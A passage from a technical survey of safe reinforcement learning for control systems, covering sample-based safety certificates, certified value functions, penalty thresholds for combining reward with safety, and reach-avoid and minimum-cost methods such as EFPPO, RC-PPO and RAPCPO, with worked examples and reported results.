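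A larger sample is necessary if the same data also determine some quantity in the certificate. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use a theorem that requires

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

samples, where d is the number of quantities to fit. With ε = 0.01, β = 0.001 and d = 1, this gives 1,582. Reducing β to one in ten billion raises it only to 4,806, but reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies the original number by ten. High confidence is cheap, and a low failure rate is expensive.

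Smith and colleagues apply the theorem to pairs of nearby starting states. They simulate both states with the same sequence of actions and record the largest gap between the two trajectories at each time step. They then lower each margin along a trajectory by the most that such a gap could change it, so that one run can certify a small ball of states.

This certificate leaves out many savable states, so a second stage adds some back during operation. The program draws a ball around the nearest point on the edge of the certified set, simulates runs from random states inside it, and shrinks the ball to exclude any states whose runs fail. It repeats this until every run in a new sample succeeds. In a simulated drone race with 12 state variables, the full system overtook an opponent safely more often than the comparison methods did.

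The statistical guarantee for the second stage covers only the final sample. It does not account for repeated attempts, and a bad ball may eventually pass by luck if the program tries often enough. Smith and colleagues leave the analysis of the repeated procedure to future work.

All these guarantees depend on how the designer draws the sample. An unsafe 1% of the region might be a narrow corridor that the task policy passes through on every run. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a set with a conformal guarantee need not be close to the full set of states the system can reach.

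### Proving safety at every state

A formal proof has to cover the rare states too. Jang and Xiao use two conditions on a learned value W, which take a simple form if W doesn't depend on time:

- W is never higher than the margin g.
- Wherever W is at least 0, some action keeps it from falling.

If the system starts where W is at least 0 and always takes such an action, W never becomes negative. The margin is at least W, so the system never fails. Control barrier functions, a common tool in control engineering, work similarly but let W fall as long as it can't drop below 0.

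For the point with brakes moving towards the right-hand wall, one candidate is W = 1 − p − kv². Under full braking, W changes at a rate of v(2k − 1). With k = ½, W stays constant, which gives the exact safe set. With k = 1, W rises, so the claimed set is safe but leaves out some safe states. With k = ¼, W falls, and the proof correctly fails, because this W accepts states from which the point cannot avoid hitting the wall.

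One line of algebra is enough to check a formula like this, but not a neural network. Chen and colleagues note that training usually enforces the conditions only at sampled states. A verifier can cover the whole state space by dividing it into boxes and computing guaranteed bounds on the network's output and slope in each, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of grid points does in a grid solver.

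Jang and Xiao use the conditions as a training target but do not claim that the finished network satisfies them. Their program rewards the network for a large safe set, penalises violations and searches for the worst violations to train on again. They also prove that the usual approach errs in the dangerous direction. In a problem without disturbances, a function that has the right final values and satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi equation almost everywhere can be higher than the true value but never lower. "Almost everywhere" excludes the creases where the slope changes abruptly, so a function can meet this condition despite an error there. In 12 obstacle settings for a simulated car, their method had a collision rate close to zero while covering about as much of the safe set as networks trained separately for each scene.

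### Extending a small proof with a learned policy

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, get a proof without having to verify a neural network. Their construction has four steps:

1. They choose an equilibrium, such as a car driving straight down its lane, and design a simple linear controller for it. Standard control theory proves that this controller can keep the system inside a small region around the equilibrium forever. They call this region the base set.
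2. They train a fallback policy to reach the base set quickly without failing. A run that arrives after N steps scores βᴺ, where β is a discount factor, and any other run scores 0. Since every successful run has a positive score, discounting cannot make a doomed state look safe in the exact solution.
3. They count a state as safe if a simulated run of the fallback policy reaches the base set within a fixed time without failing.
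4. They train a task policy with an extra layer that replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that keeps such a run available. The layer finds the permitted actions by calculating how the simulated run would change if the current state shifted slightly.

The fallback policy leads from any state that passes the third step to the base set, where the linear controller takes over. Poor training can shrink the resulting safe set but can't make it unsafe.

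The proof assumes that the model is known and deterministic, that the controls enter it linearly, and that every run starts inside the safe set. It also assumes that the program enforces the constraints exactly. In practice the program checks only a finite number of points along each simulated run, so the checks have to be close enough together and the controller fast enough.

Yun and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables and a drone with ten. The car had to follow a winding path that left its lane, and the drone had to fly a loop whose top was half a metre above a ceiling, so neither could stay safe without some tracking error. They trained each method ten times and tested it on 10,000 runs in total. The table also includes constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a well-known CMDP method, and SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained with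 a large penalty for violations.

| Method | Car: safe runs | Car: sideways error | Drone: safe runs | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| New method, hand-designed fallback | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New method, learned fallback | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The hand-designed and learned fallbacks were equally safe, as expected from the proof, so the benefit of learning was a larger safe set. For the drone, learning raised the share of task-relevant states from which the fallback could recover from 60% to 84%, and from 36% to 69% near the ceiling. For the car, a grid solver could compute the largest possible safe set exactly. With a longer time limit for reaching the base set, the learned fallback's safe set covered 98% of it, measured at a single speed. There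 is no such comparison for the drone.

The extra layer provides all of the safety. No run was safe when Yun and colleagues removed it from the trained drone controller. Adding it to a policy trained without it made every run safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse.

The method has not yet been extended to uncertain dynamics or camera-based constraints, or tested on hardware. If the designer learns the model from data, the result is weaker than a proof. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) puts error intervals around a learned model's predictions and checks whether the system stays safe within them for a fixed number of steps. Because the intervals come from a sample, the safety result holds only at a chosen confidence level.

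## Why the task reward is left out

A fallback policy can pass every check described so far without doing anything useful. So and colleagues remark that because "we only have a safety objective and no task objective", the usual problem of balancing safety against performance disappears, but this doesn't justify the choice. The four main arguments for leaving reward out differ a lot in strength. One is that a sum of rewards and penalties can't put safety first, which is false for deterministic systems, at least in theory.

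### What a safety-only policy gives up

Suppose the point with brakes has a task whose reward at every step is minus the distance to the nearer of p = 2 and p = −2. Both targets lie behind the walls, so the point can approach them but never safely reach them.

The point is safest at rest at p = 0, where its safety value is 1. Staying there gives a reward of −2 per step, for a return of −200 with γ = 0.99. The best safe policy moves to a wall and stops there, where the reward is −1 per step and the return from then on is −100. At 50 steps per unit of time, the trip from the middle takes 100 steps, and the return including the trip is about −138. The return approaches −100 as the starting point gets closer to the wall.

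A safety signal alone gives the learner no reason to make this trip. Under the margin signal, the trip lowers the score from 1 to 0. Under the 0-or-−1 signal, resting and moving both score 0, so training could produce either behavior.

Reward alone is no better. Suppose that hitting the wall ends the run but carries no penalty. A policy that accelerates straight into the wall hits it after 71 steps and returns about −88, compared with −138 for the best safe policy. Crashing gives the higher return because it ends the run before more negative rewards add up, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would learn to crash.

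### A minimum and a sum need different recursions

The return adds up rewards, while the safety value takes the lowest margin, so the two follow different recursions. Simply adding reward to the safety Bellman equation, to get V(s) = min{g(s), r + maxₐ V(s′)}, can make unsafe states look safe. If a crash has a margin of −0.2 and every step earns 0.1, a state three steps before an unavoidable crash gets a positive value, −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1.

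This explains why the safety equation can't include reward, but it doesn't rule out using a sum for both safety and reward. The 0-or-−1 signal is already summed, and that sum identifies the same safe set as the minimum. The sum loses the extra information in the margin, which is a reason to prefer the minimum but doesn't justify leaving out the task.

### Learning what is possible

A critic trained on a reward-seeking policy, as in SQRL and Recovery RL, estimates only how safe that policy is, not how safe the safest possible policy would be. For example, from p = 0.5 and v = 0.8 the point can still brake in time, but a policy that keeps accelerating towards p = 2 hits the wall, so its critic would score the state as a failure. A filter that used this critic would take over much too early.

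A better argument for leaving out task reward is that the safe set depends only on the dynamics and the failure set. Recovering the safe set from a value function that includes reward is possible, but takes extra knowledge. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a simplified satellite that can thrust towards or away from a planet, and fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. With no task reward and a penalty for failure, safe states have a value of 0 and states where failure is unavoidable have a negative value, so a threshold of 0 separates them. With a reward that penalizes speed and thrust, the right threshold lay between −4.54 and −4.53. A threshold of 0 then picked out only part of the safe set, and there might be no way to keep the satellite inside that part.

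The argument applies to what the critic learns to predict, not to the data it learns from. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a drawback of collecting data only with the safety policy. A robot trained only to avoid spilling a bag of sweets may never grasp the bag. Its critic then has almost no experience of dragging the bag along a table, even though a filter has to score that kind of action.

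Designers can fix this without putting reward into the critic's target. In *FAITH* (2026), the safety critic learns from steps stored while a task policy is training, including old unsafe steps and steps near the edge of the safe set.

### One safe set for many tasks

If the point's targets moved from ±2 to somewhere between the walls, its safe set would stay the same, so a designer could keep the critic and the fallback policy and retrain only the task policy. The simulation check that Hsu and colleagues describe can check actions proposed by any policy, whatever its goal. Oh and colleagues prove that training the safety and task parts separately need not reduce return in the long run, as discussed in the section on safety filters.

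A policy trained on a mixture of task reward and safety penalties must be retrained when the task changes. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) trained policies that switch a vehicle between an untrusted controller and a safety controller as it follows a leader. In the simplest car-following scenario, a policy rewarded for using the untrusted controller used it 65% of the time, while one rewarded for staying in position behind the leader used it 6% of the time. The failure set was the same for both, but each reward needed its own training run.

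The benefit of reuse depends on the machine. A robot with one permanent job gains little from it, and a change in the dynamics, such as a heavier load that weakens the brakes, also changes the safe set. Miller and colleagues also point out two disadvantages of a separate filter: it must stay in place as long as the system operates, and adding it only after training may leave the policy with less than the best possible return.

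### How large a penalty has to be

The remaining argument is that a weighted sum of task reward and failure penalty cannot put safety first. If the penalty is small, enough reward can outweigh a crash. An infinite penalty would put safety first, but no learning algorithm can use one. The argument therefore depends on whether some finite penalty is enough.

Assume that the system is deterministic and that every reward is between 0 and R. Assume also that once the system leaves the safe set, it fails within T steps whatever it does. Failure costs a penalty P and ends the run. At the edge of the safe set, the policy has two options:

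- If it stays in the safe set forever, its return is at least 0.
- If it leaves, it earns at most R at each of T steps, worth R(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) in total. Then it pays the penalty, which discounting has reduced to γᵀP.

An earlier failure would only make leaving less attractive, since the policy would collect less reward and the penalty would count for more. Leaving is therefore always worse if R(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀP is below zero, which means that

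P > R(γ⁻ᵀ − 1)/(1 − γ)

is large enough. The next table gives this threshold for several values of T and γ.

| Steps from leaving the safe set to failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1R | 1.01R | 1.001R |
| 10 | 19R | 10.6R | 10.1R |
| 100 | about 376,000R | 173R | 105R |
| 500 | about 8 × 10²³R | 15,120R | 649R |

The penalty has to grow exponentially with T because discounting shrinks it exponentially over the delay before the policy receives it. A higher γ allows a smaller penalty but slows learning.

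Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive an equivalent bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and illustrate it with a car braking for a pedestrian. Their version applies a smaller penalty at every step after failure, and the total is the same as here when the lowest reward is 0. They argue that in practice a system only has to look a few steps ahead to avoid failure, and they use 10 steps with γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a single penalty of 10.6R. Their program estimates the highest and lowest rewards from experience and adjusts the penalty as it learns.

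For the point with brakes, no speed in the safe set is above 2, so a doomed run lasts at most about 100 steps. The rewards lie between −2 and −1, so the penalty must also outweigh the benefit of ending the negative rewards early. The same reasoning gives a threshold of 373, which is cautious because the bound combines the worst safe policy with the best unsafe one. For a point that starts at rest in the middle, a penalty of about 103 already makes stopping at the wall better than crashing.

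A designer can also reduce T by penalising an earlier event. Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives off a shelf and breaks when it hits the ground. If the penalty applies only on landing, a longer fall requires a larger penalty, so they advise penalising the first sign of unavoidable failure. The earliest option is to apply the penalty as soon as the system leaves the safe set. T is then 1, and a penalty of 1.01R is enough with γ = 0.99. But this requires knowing the safe set, which the safety-only methods try to learn.

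### The case for a single sum

Massiani and colleagues make the strongest theoretical case for combining reward and safety in a single sum. They assume that the system is deterministic and that there is an upper limit on the time from leaving the safe set to failure. They then prove that, for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy stays safe from every state in the safe set and earns the highest return that any safe policy can earn.

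In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm, because a safe policy never incurs it. A larger penalty lowers only the returns of policies that fail, so designers don't need to find the exact threshold as long as the penalty is above it.

The threshold depends heavily on the reward. Massiani and colleagues calculated it for their satellite with γ = 0.6 and three different rewards:

- A reward of 1 for holding one particular orbit, and 0 otherwise, needed only a penalty above zero, because no doomed state earned anything.
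- A reward of 1 for being anywhere near the right distance from the planet needed a penalty of 111. A satellite moving too fast to save itself could still collect some reward on its way through.
- The reward that charged for speed and thrust needed a penalty of 136, because it made some safe states look worse than doomed ones.

Miller and colleagues reach a similar result with a different argument. In a deterministic system with n states, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state either fails within n steps or repeats itself and never fails. They set the penalty for failing at r_max/(γⁿ(1 − γ)), where r_max is the highest reward and no reward is negative. This penalty is large enough to make the return of any failing policy negative, even if it earns r_max at every other step. If the best return is at least 0, the policy that achieves it is safe and has the highest return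 of any safe policy. If the best return is negative, no safe policy exists from that starting state.

This penalty is enormous when there are many states. With γ = 0.99, it would be about 2 × 10¹³ times the highest reward for the point with brakes on a grid of 2,601 cells. In their experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the episode length, which was 150 or 400 steps. With γ = 0.995, this gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485 times the highest reward. These are large enough to deter any failure within an episode, but the guarantee doesn't cover later failures.

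Miller and colleagues trained policies for five simulated scenarios, from two cars in a line to a fleet of aircraft, with two rewards in each. None of the policies failed in 100 random tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since 100 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. They also evaluated each policy after every round of training and picked the best performer from the versions that had been safe. A more conventional method, which predicts the states that the vehicle could reach, also had no failures in these tests.

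The results were less impressive than the theory suggests. In most scenarios the learned policy used the untrusted controller much more than the conventional method did, which was the goal. But it used that controller less in two scenarios, 53% of the time compared with 78% when there was an obstacle, and 47% compared with 54% with a fleet. Miller and colleagues conclude that training had produced safe policies there, but not optimal ones.

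### Why large penalties are hard to learn from

The proofs are about exact solutions, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the values. In an exact solution, the penalty has no effect on values inside the safe set. But a network shares its parameters across states, so a large negative value just outside the set can distort its estimates inside it.

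Another problem is that the penalty is much larger than the task return. With γ = 0.99, the task return is never more than 100R. If the penalty is 15,120R, a 1% error in it is 151R, more than the difference between the best and worst possible ways of doing the task. Near the edge of the safe set, the critic would need a very small relative error before the policy could learn anything about the task.

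*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off in a small grid world where a program had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The best policies were unsafe when the penalty was small, and learning took longer when it was large. Their method sets the penalty automatically, as the gap between the highest and lowest values the critic has predicted so far.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested their method on a harder problem, in which a simulated robot had to reach a goal among obstacles and any collision ended the run. Averaged over ten training runs, their method failed far less often than ordinary reinforcement learning and two CMDP methods, even though the CMDP methods had a cost budget of zero. Its returns were also lower, which they attribute to the reward function favouring direct, risky routes by rewarding movement towards the goal.

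Thomas and colleagues had more success with return. They trained simulated walking and running robots, using a learned model of the dynamics to predict falls. Their method achieved similar returns to several other safe reinforcement learning methods, including SQRL and Recovery RL, with far fewer falls during training. Before training, they removed the bonus these tasks normally give for staying upright, because it would have made part of the safety objective part of the reward.

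### When outcomes are random

The derivation above compares a policy that never fails with one that always does. If outcomes are random, two policies may differ only slightly in how often they fail, and the penalty has to be large enough to make that small difference matter.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a formula for the penalty in tasks that always end in a goal or in failure. A penalty above (R_max − R_min)D/C leads to the lowest possible chance of failure. D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely, based on the two policies that differ least. In a deterministic task with a reachable safe goal, C is 1. If two policies finish safely in 99.9% and 99.8% of runs, C can be as low as 0.001, and the penalty has to be a thousand times larger than when C is 1.

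Miller and colleagues extend their proof to random outcomes by dividing the penalty by the probability of the least likely path of n steps. If each of 100 steps is a coin flip, the penalty grows by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Randomness in the policy causes a milder problem. Many standard algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), add a bonus for acting unpredictably, which helps the program explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that with this bonus no finite penalty rules out unsafe actions completely, because the optimal policy gives every action some chance of being chosen. But a large enough penalty makes the chance of each unsafe action as small as the designer likes. The policy's most likely action is then safe, so a designer can train with the bonus and afterwards have the program always take that action.

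The bonus also tends to keep the policy away from the edge of the safe set, where fewer actions are safe and the policy has less room to be unpredictable. In tests on a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained with a larger bonus coped better with noise added to their actions. But a larger bonus needs a larger penalty to offset it, and it can keep the policy from doing the task. With a large bonus, some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

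A penalty for failure can rule out failure altogether, but it can't reliably hold the risk at a small level that the designer chooses. Massiani and colleagues describe a system that can either stay where it is or take a rewarded action that leads to failure. The best policy within the allowed risk takes that action 10% of the time. But the optimal policy under a penalty always takes it if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy has the same return, from the one that never fails to the one that always fails.

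### A direct comparison

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues compared a penalised sum with the reach-avoid objective on the same problem. A point moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer sideways. It has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle or leaving the area. The sum added 1 for each step in the target and subtracted 0.1 or 1 for each step in the failure set. The team trained each version 50 times and tested it from 1,281 starting positions.

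The sum gave reasonable results only with the larger penalty. Even then, its policy reached the target safely less often than the reach-avoid version, and its paths often passed close to the obstacles. The small penalty was too weak because a collision did not end the run, so a policy could cut through an obstacle, lose 0.1 for each step inside it and then gain 1 for each step in the target.

Hsu and colleagues then tried a layout with two thin obstacles. The reach-avoid policy succeeded from nearly every position where success was possible, while the policy trained on the sum succeeded only from positions near the target. Cutting through a thin obstacle incurs an especially small total penalty because the point spends so few steps inside it. Ending each run at the first collision improved the results at the sides, but the policies still ran into the obstacles from the central region below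 them.

The remaining failures probably come from the learning rather than from the sum itself. Once a collision ends the run, colliding always scores worse than reaching the target, so an exact solution would avoid the obstacles wherever possible. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the values change too abruptly at the obstacles for the information to spread to the states below.

The comparison also used different discounts for the two objectives, 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for reach-avoid. With γ = 0.95, a reward or penalty 100 steps away keeps only 0.6% of its weight, compared with 99% for γ = 0.9999. Distant events therefore had little effect on the policy trained on the sum, and some of its failures may come from the discount rather than from adding reward and safety together.

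## Adding a goal, and then a cost, to avoidance

A robot that never moves can solve the avoid problem perfectly, as the point with brakes does by resting in the middle. With a target set, the robot must also reach a state where the target margin l(s) is non-negative, without failing first.

Suppose the target covers positions from 0.5 to 0.7, with l = 0.1 − |p − 0.6|. If the point stays at rest in the middle, l remains −0.5, so the run now scores −0.5. If the point moves to 0.6, it ends with a target margin of 0.1, and its lowest safety margin on the way is 0.4. The score is the smaller of the two, 0.1, which is positive, so the run succeeds.

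### One recursion for reaching and avoiding

The earlier example of the point with brakes showed that the reach-avoid set differs from the overlap of the states that can reach the target and the states that can stay safe. One reason is that it includes doomed states from which the system can reach the target before it fails. Hsu and colleagues explain why a designer might want to count these states as successes. A car might have to stay out of an intersection until cross traffic can see it. Once the car reaches a visible position, entering is no longer a failure, so it doesn't matter whether the car could still have stopped.

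The recursion comes from comparing two options at each state s. If the run ends here, it scores min{l(s), g(s)}. If it continues, the current margin still counts, so the best possible score is min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}. The value is the higher of the two, and since g(s) caps both, it can move to the outside:

V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), maxₐ V(s′)}}

The maximum preserves a success once the system has reached the target, and the minimum prevents a later success from making up for a failure now.

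Like the safety Bellman equation, this one has false solutions, but here they are too optimistic. If the initial guess is 0.3 for every state, every update gives the resting point in the middle a value of min{1, max{−0.5, 0.3}} = 0.3. The value stays at 0.3 even if the target is impossible to reach, because each update reuses the initial guess that the target will be reached later.

### Why this discount errs on the safe side

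Hsu and colleagues again treat γ as the probability that the run continues:

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{l(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{l(s), maxₐ V(s′)}}

The first term is the score for stopping immediately. The true value already includes stopping as an option, so this term can never exceed the true value, and mixing it in can only lower the result. In the avoid problem, discounting has the opposite effect and can make states look safe even when failure is unavoidable.

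Suppose a chain of safe states leads to the target, with g = 1 throughout and l = −1 until the target, where l = 1. The discounted value n steps from the target is 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this value is negative at 69 or more steps from the target, so a guaranteed success looks like a failure. With γ = 0.9999, this happens only at 6,932 or more steps.

Hsu and colleagues prove that the set of states with a non-negative value grows as γ rises and, under mild conditions, approaches the true reach-avoid set. The proof covers exact solutions, but their trained critics falsely predicted success more often than failure. They found that starting with γ = 0.99 made learning extremely slow, so in some experiments they started at 0.8 and repeatedly halved the gap between γ and 1, capping γ at 0.999999.

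A different discount gives the exact set for every γ. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply γ to the future value alone. Without the worst-case disturbance that they also include, their equation is

V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), γ maxₐ V(s′)}}

In the chain, this gives γⁿ, which is positive at any distance. This has the same drawback as El-Hajj and colleagues' avoid equation. A distant success scores barely above 0, so a network can easily fail to distinguish it from a safe run that never reaches the goal.

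Because networks make such errors, Li and colleagues subtract a small constant from the value at every update to keep the estimate conservative. This can undo the advantage of their equation. With γ = 0.99 and a constant of 0.01, the target in the chain again looks out of reach from 69 steps away.

### What a successful route can cost

Without a discount, the reach-avoid value doesn't depend on how much fuel or time a route takes. Suppose the point starts at rest in the middle and uses fuel at a rate equal to the square of its acceleration. Under full acceleration, it reaches p = 0.6 after about 1.1 units of time and uses 1.1 units of fuel. If it accelerates for only 0.1 units of time and then coasts, it arrives after about 6 units of time and uses 0.1 units of fuel. Both routes score 0.1. Discounting favours the faster route, even though it uses eleven times as much fuel.

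Another problem with the faster route is that the run counts as a success even though the point is moving at 1.1 at p = 0.6, too fast to stop before the wall.

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) therefore requires the system to settle in the target and to stay out of the failure set forever. The paper illustrates the difference with a point mass whose target is the position p = 1, at any speed. A controller that reaches the target as quickly as possible moves back and forth through it, while one trained to settle there takes longer to arrive but stays.

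### Turning the cost into a budget

Adding a cost brings back the problem of combining a sum with a minimum. The epigraph method, which comes from optimisation theory, solves it with a budget z. For a given z, the program looks for a policy that meets the constraints and has a total cost of at most z. It then finds the smallest z for which such a policy exists. (The epigraph of a function is the region on and above its graph. Here, it contains every budget that is large enough.)

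For example, a robot might have two routes to its charging dock:

- The direct route takes three steps that cost 4 each, for a total of 12. Its reach-avoid score is 0.3.
- The detour takes five steps that cost 1 each, for a total of 5. It passes closer to an obstacle, so its score is 0.2.

The direct route scores highest on the reach-avoid objective alone. With a budget z, each route's score is the smaller of its reach-avoid score and its remaining budget, which is z minus the route's total cost.

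| Budget z | Direct route | Detour | Preferred route | Is the budget enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −8 | −1 | Detour | No |
| 5 | −7 | 0 | Detour | Yes |
| 8 | −4 | 0.2 | Detour | Yes |
| 13 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Direct | Yes |

The smallest sufficient budget is 5, the lowest cost of any successful route. A budget of 13 is also sufficient, but it is so large that cost no longer affects the choice. The program therefore has to find the smallest sufficient budget.

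### Settling in a target at the lowest cost

So and Fan use a cost c(s) that is zero in the target and positive elsewhere. Over an endless run, the total cost can stay finite only if the cost per step shrinks towards zero, so minimising the total encourages the system to settle. They prove stability for the problem without safety constraints, but leave the constrained case to future work.

The budget becomes part of the state. With the signs used here, the recursion is

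W(s, z) = min{g(s), maxₐ W(s′, z − c(s))}

Each step subtracts its cost from the budget, and whatever is left at the end of the run counts as one more margin. The state therefore keeps track of the summed cost, and the value is still the minimum of the margins. No amount of leftover budget can raise that minimum above a negative margin, so doomed states can't look safe the way they did when reward was added directly to the safety equation.

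Their algorithm, EFPPO, has two stages:

1. It trains a policy and a critic with a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each run starts from a random state with a random budget, so the policy learns what to do with any budget.
2. It fixes the policy and finds the smallest sufficient budget for a sample of states by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the answer. A second network learns to predict this budget from the state.

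In many CMDP methods, by contrast, the penalty weight rises as long as violations continue. If some starting states are doomed, the violations never stop, so the weight keeps growing until it reaches a cap or training becomes unstable. A larger budget doesn't magnify the learning signal the way a larger penalty weight does. The budget's range is also easier to choose, because the budget has the same units as the cost.

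The simplest test in So and Fan's paper was almost the same as the point with brakes, but added a speed limit and a target between 0.65 and 0.85. Starting from the safe set, EFPPO always stayed safe and settled in the target, at an average cost of 1.285. PPO with a penalty weight of 10 did too, at a cost of 1.299, so the budget made little difference once the penalty was large enough.

The difference was larger for a simulated F-16 with 17 state variables. The aircraft had to settle between 50 and 150 feet above the ground without leaving a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high.

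| Method | Stayed safe | Settled in the target |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 91.7% |
| PPO, penalty weight 1 | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| PPO, penalty weight 10 | 0% | 9.2% |
| CMDP method with an adjustable penalty | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO, budget fixed at 0 | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| EFPPO, budget fixed at 1.8 | 85.6% | 2.2% |
| EFPPO, smallest sufficient budget | 82.3% | 84.3% |

So and Fan emphasise the 70-fold improvement in settling over the CMDP method, but PPO with a penalty weight of 1 is a stronger competitor. EFPPO beat it by about 17 percentage points on safety and 10 on settling. With a budget of 1.8, the aircraft usually stayed safe but hardly ever settled in the target, like a robot that solves the avoid problem by standing still. It may be impossible to stay safe from some of the random starting states, so the highest possible safety rate is unknown.

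EFPPO needs a simulator, and it doesn't account for errors in the model of the dynamics.

### RC-PPO: the cheapest safe route to a target

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) applies the budget to tasks that end when the system first enters the target. Its method, RC-PPO, minimises the total cost up to that point.

It adds two quantities to the state: the remaining budget z and a flag that records whether the system has ever failed. A run succeeds if, at some moment, the system is in the target, the flag shows no failure and z is at least 0. The flag makes avoidance part of the target, so only a reaching problem is left to solve. Like EFPPO, it trains one policy for all budgets, then uses bisection to find the smallest budget that works.

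The flag simplifies the algorithm, but a policy that crashes can get the same score as one that stays safe without reaching the target. Training may therefore not discourage crashes from states where the target is out of reach.

RC-PPO also uses Hsu and colleagues' discount, which makes some successes look like failures, so the smallest budget that appears to work can be higher than the true minimum. As So and colleagues prove, the program still recognises every success if successful scores stay far enough above zero, and they therefore give target states a margin of 300. This margin may not help a run on exactly the minimum budget, because the score also depends on the leftover budget, which is then zero.

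The experiments compared RC-PPO with other methods on six simulated tasks: a pendulum, a point robot, a hopping robot, a half-cheetah, a fixed-wing aircraft and a quadrotor flying through a windy city. When the other methods received a reward only at the target, they rarely reached it. With extra reward for getting closer, the best of them reached it about as often as RC-PPO, but RC-PPO's costs were up to 57% lower.

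The trajectories show where some of the savings came from. RC-PPO swung the pendulum back and forth to build up energy, which took longer but used less effort. The quadrotor uses power just to stay in the air, so RC-PPO first flew it downwind to arrive sooner.

The pendulum task had no failure set, so RC-PPO's lower cost there is not evidence of safety. Adding noise to the actions also narrowed its advantage. Without noise, RC-PPO's cost was 35.3, compared with 92.0 for the next best method that always reached the target. With the most noise, the costs were 132.9 and 150.2.

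### Could a weighted sum do the same?

According to So and colleagues, a weighted sum of goal rewards and costs can miss the lowest-cost policy that reaches a goal, whatever the weights. In their example, the system starts in state A or B with equal probability. From A, it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The best policy reaches the goal that costs 10 from A and the only goal from B.

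The low-cost goal has a reward of 10, and the other two have a reward of 20. The system chooses the low-cost goal from A only if the weight on cost is above 1. But it gives up at B unless the weight is below two thirds, so no weight meets both conditions.

This argument depends on the unequal rewards. If every goal earned 40 and the weight on cost were 1, the system would choose the lower-cost goal from A (30 against 20) and the goal from B (10 against 0). In a deterministic problem without discounting, giving every goal the same reward is enough, as long as that reward exceeds the cost of the lowest-cost successful route from each start. A designer can set the reward using an upper limit on the cost, which RC-PPO also needs to choose its range of budgets.

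The experiments are better evidence for RC-PPO. So and colleagues trained PPO with many combinations of goal reward, penalty for not being at the goal, and weight on cost. None matched RC-PPO's combination of cost and success rate. Suitable weights exist in theory, so the budget probably helps mainly by making the problem easier to learn.

### When the route is partly random

RC-PPO assumes deterministic dynamics. If outcomes are random, the same policy may reach the target in some runs and not in others. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore minimize expected cost among policies that reach the target safely with at least a chosen probability p.

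Their method, RAPCPO, has no budget or flag. It estimates success with a critic whose target margin l is M in the target and negative elsewhere, and whose safety margin g is −M in the failure set and M elsewhere. The recursion is

V(s) = min{g(s), max{l(s), γE[V(s′)]}}

where E is the average over what happens next under the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that when V(s) is positive, V(s)/M is never higher than the policy's true probability of success. They call this lower bound a reach-avoid probability certificate. It holds because a run that reaches the target after T steps contributes at most γᵀM, and a run that doesn't succeed contributes nothing positive.

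The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds in exactly 100 steps gets a certificate of only 37%. RAPCPO therefore trains another network to predict the average of γᵀ over successful runs, and divides the certificate by that prediction, which gives 100% in this example. But the network learns from sampled runs, and if its prediction is too low, the corrected estimate is too high. Pan and colleagues use this estimate to guide training and don't present it as a certified bound.

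The corrected estimate can also be too low. If the next step leads to the target with probability 80% and to failure with probability 20%, the average is 0.8M − 0.2M = 0.6M before discounting, so the corrected estimate is 60% instead of the true 80%.

During training, the program lowers the cost in states where the estimate is at least p. In other states, it concentrates on reaching the target. Where lowering the cost would reduce the chance of success, it removes the conflicting part of each update.

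Pan and colleagues set p to 0.5 and tested RAPCPO on several of RC-PPO's tasks, adding 10% noise to the actions of the hopping robot and the half-cheetah. RAPCPO succeeded in about 94% of runs with the hopping robot and 80% with the half-cheetah. RAPCPO's average costs were 34–43% lower than RC-PPO's across these two tasks and two deterministic ones.

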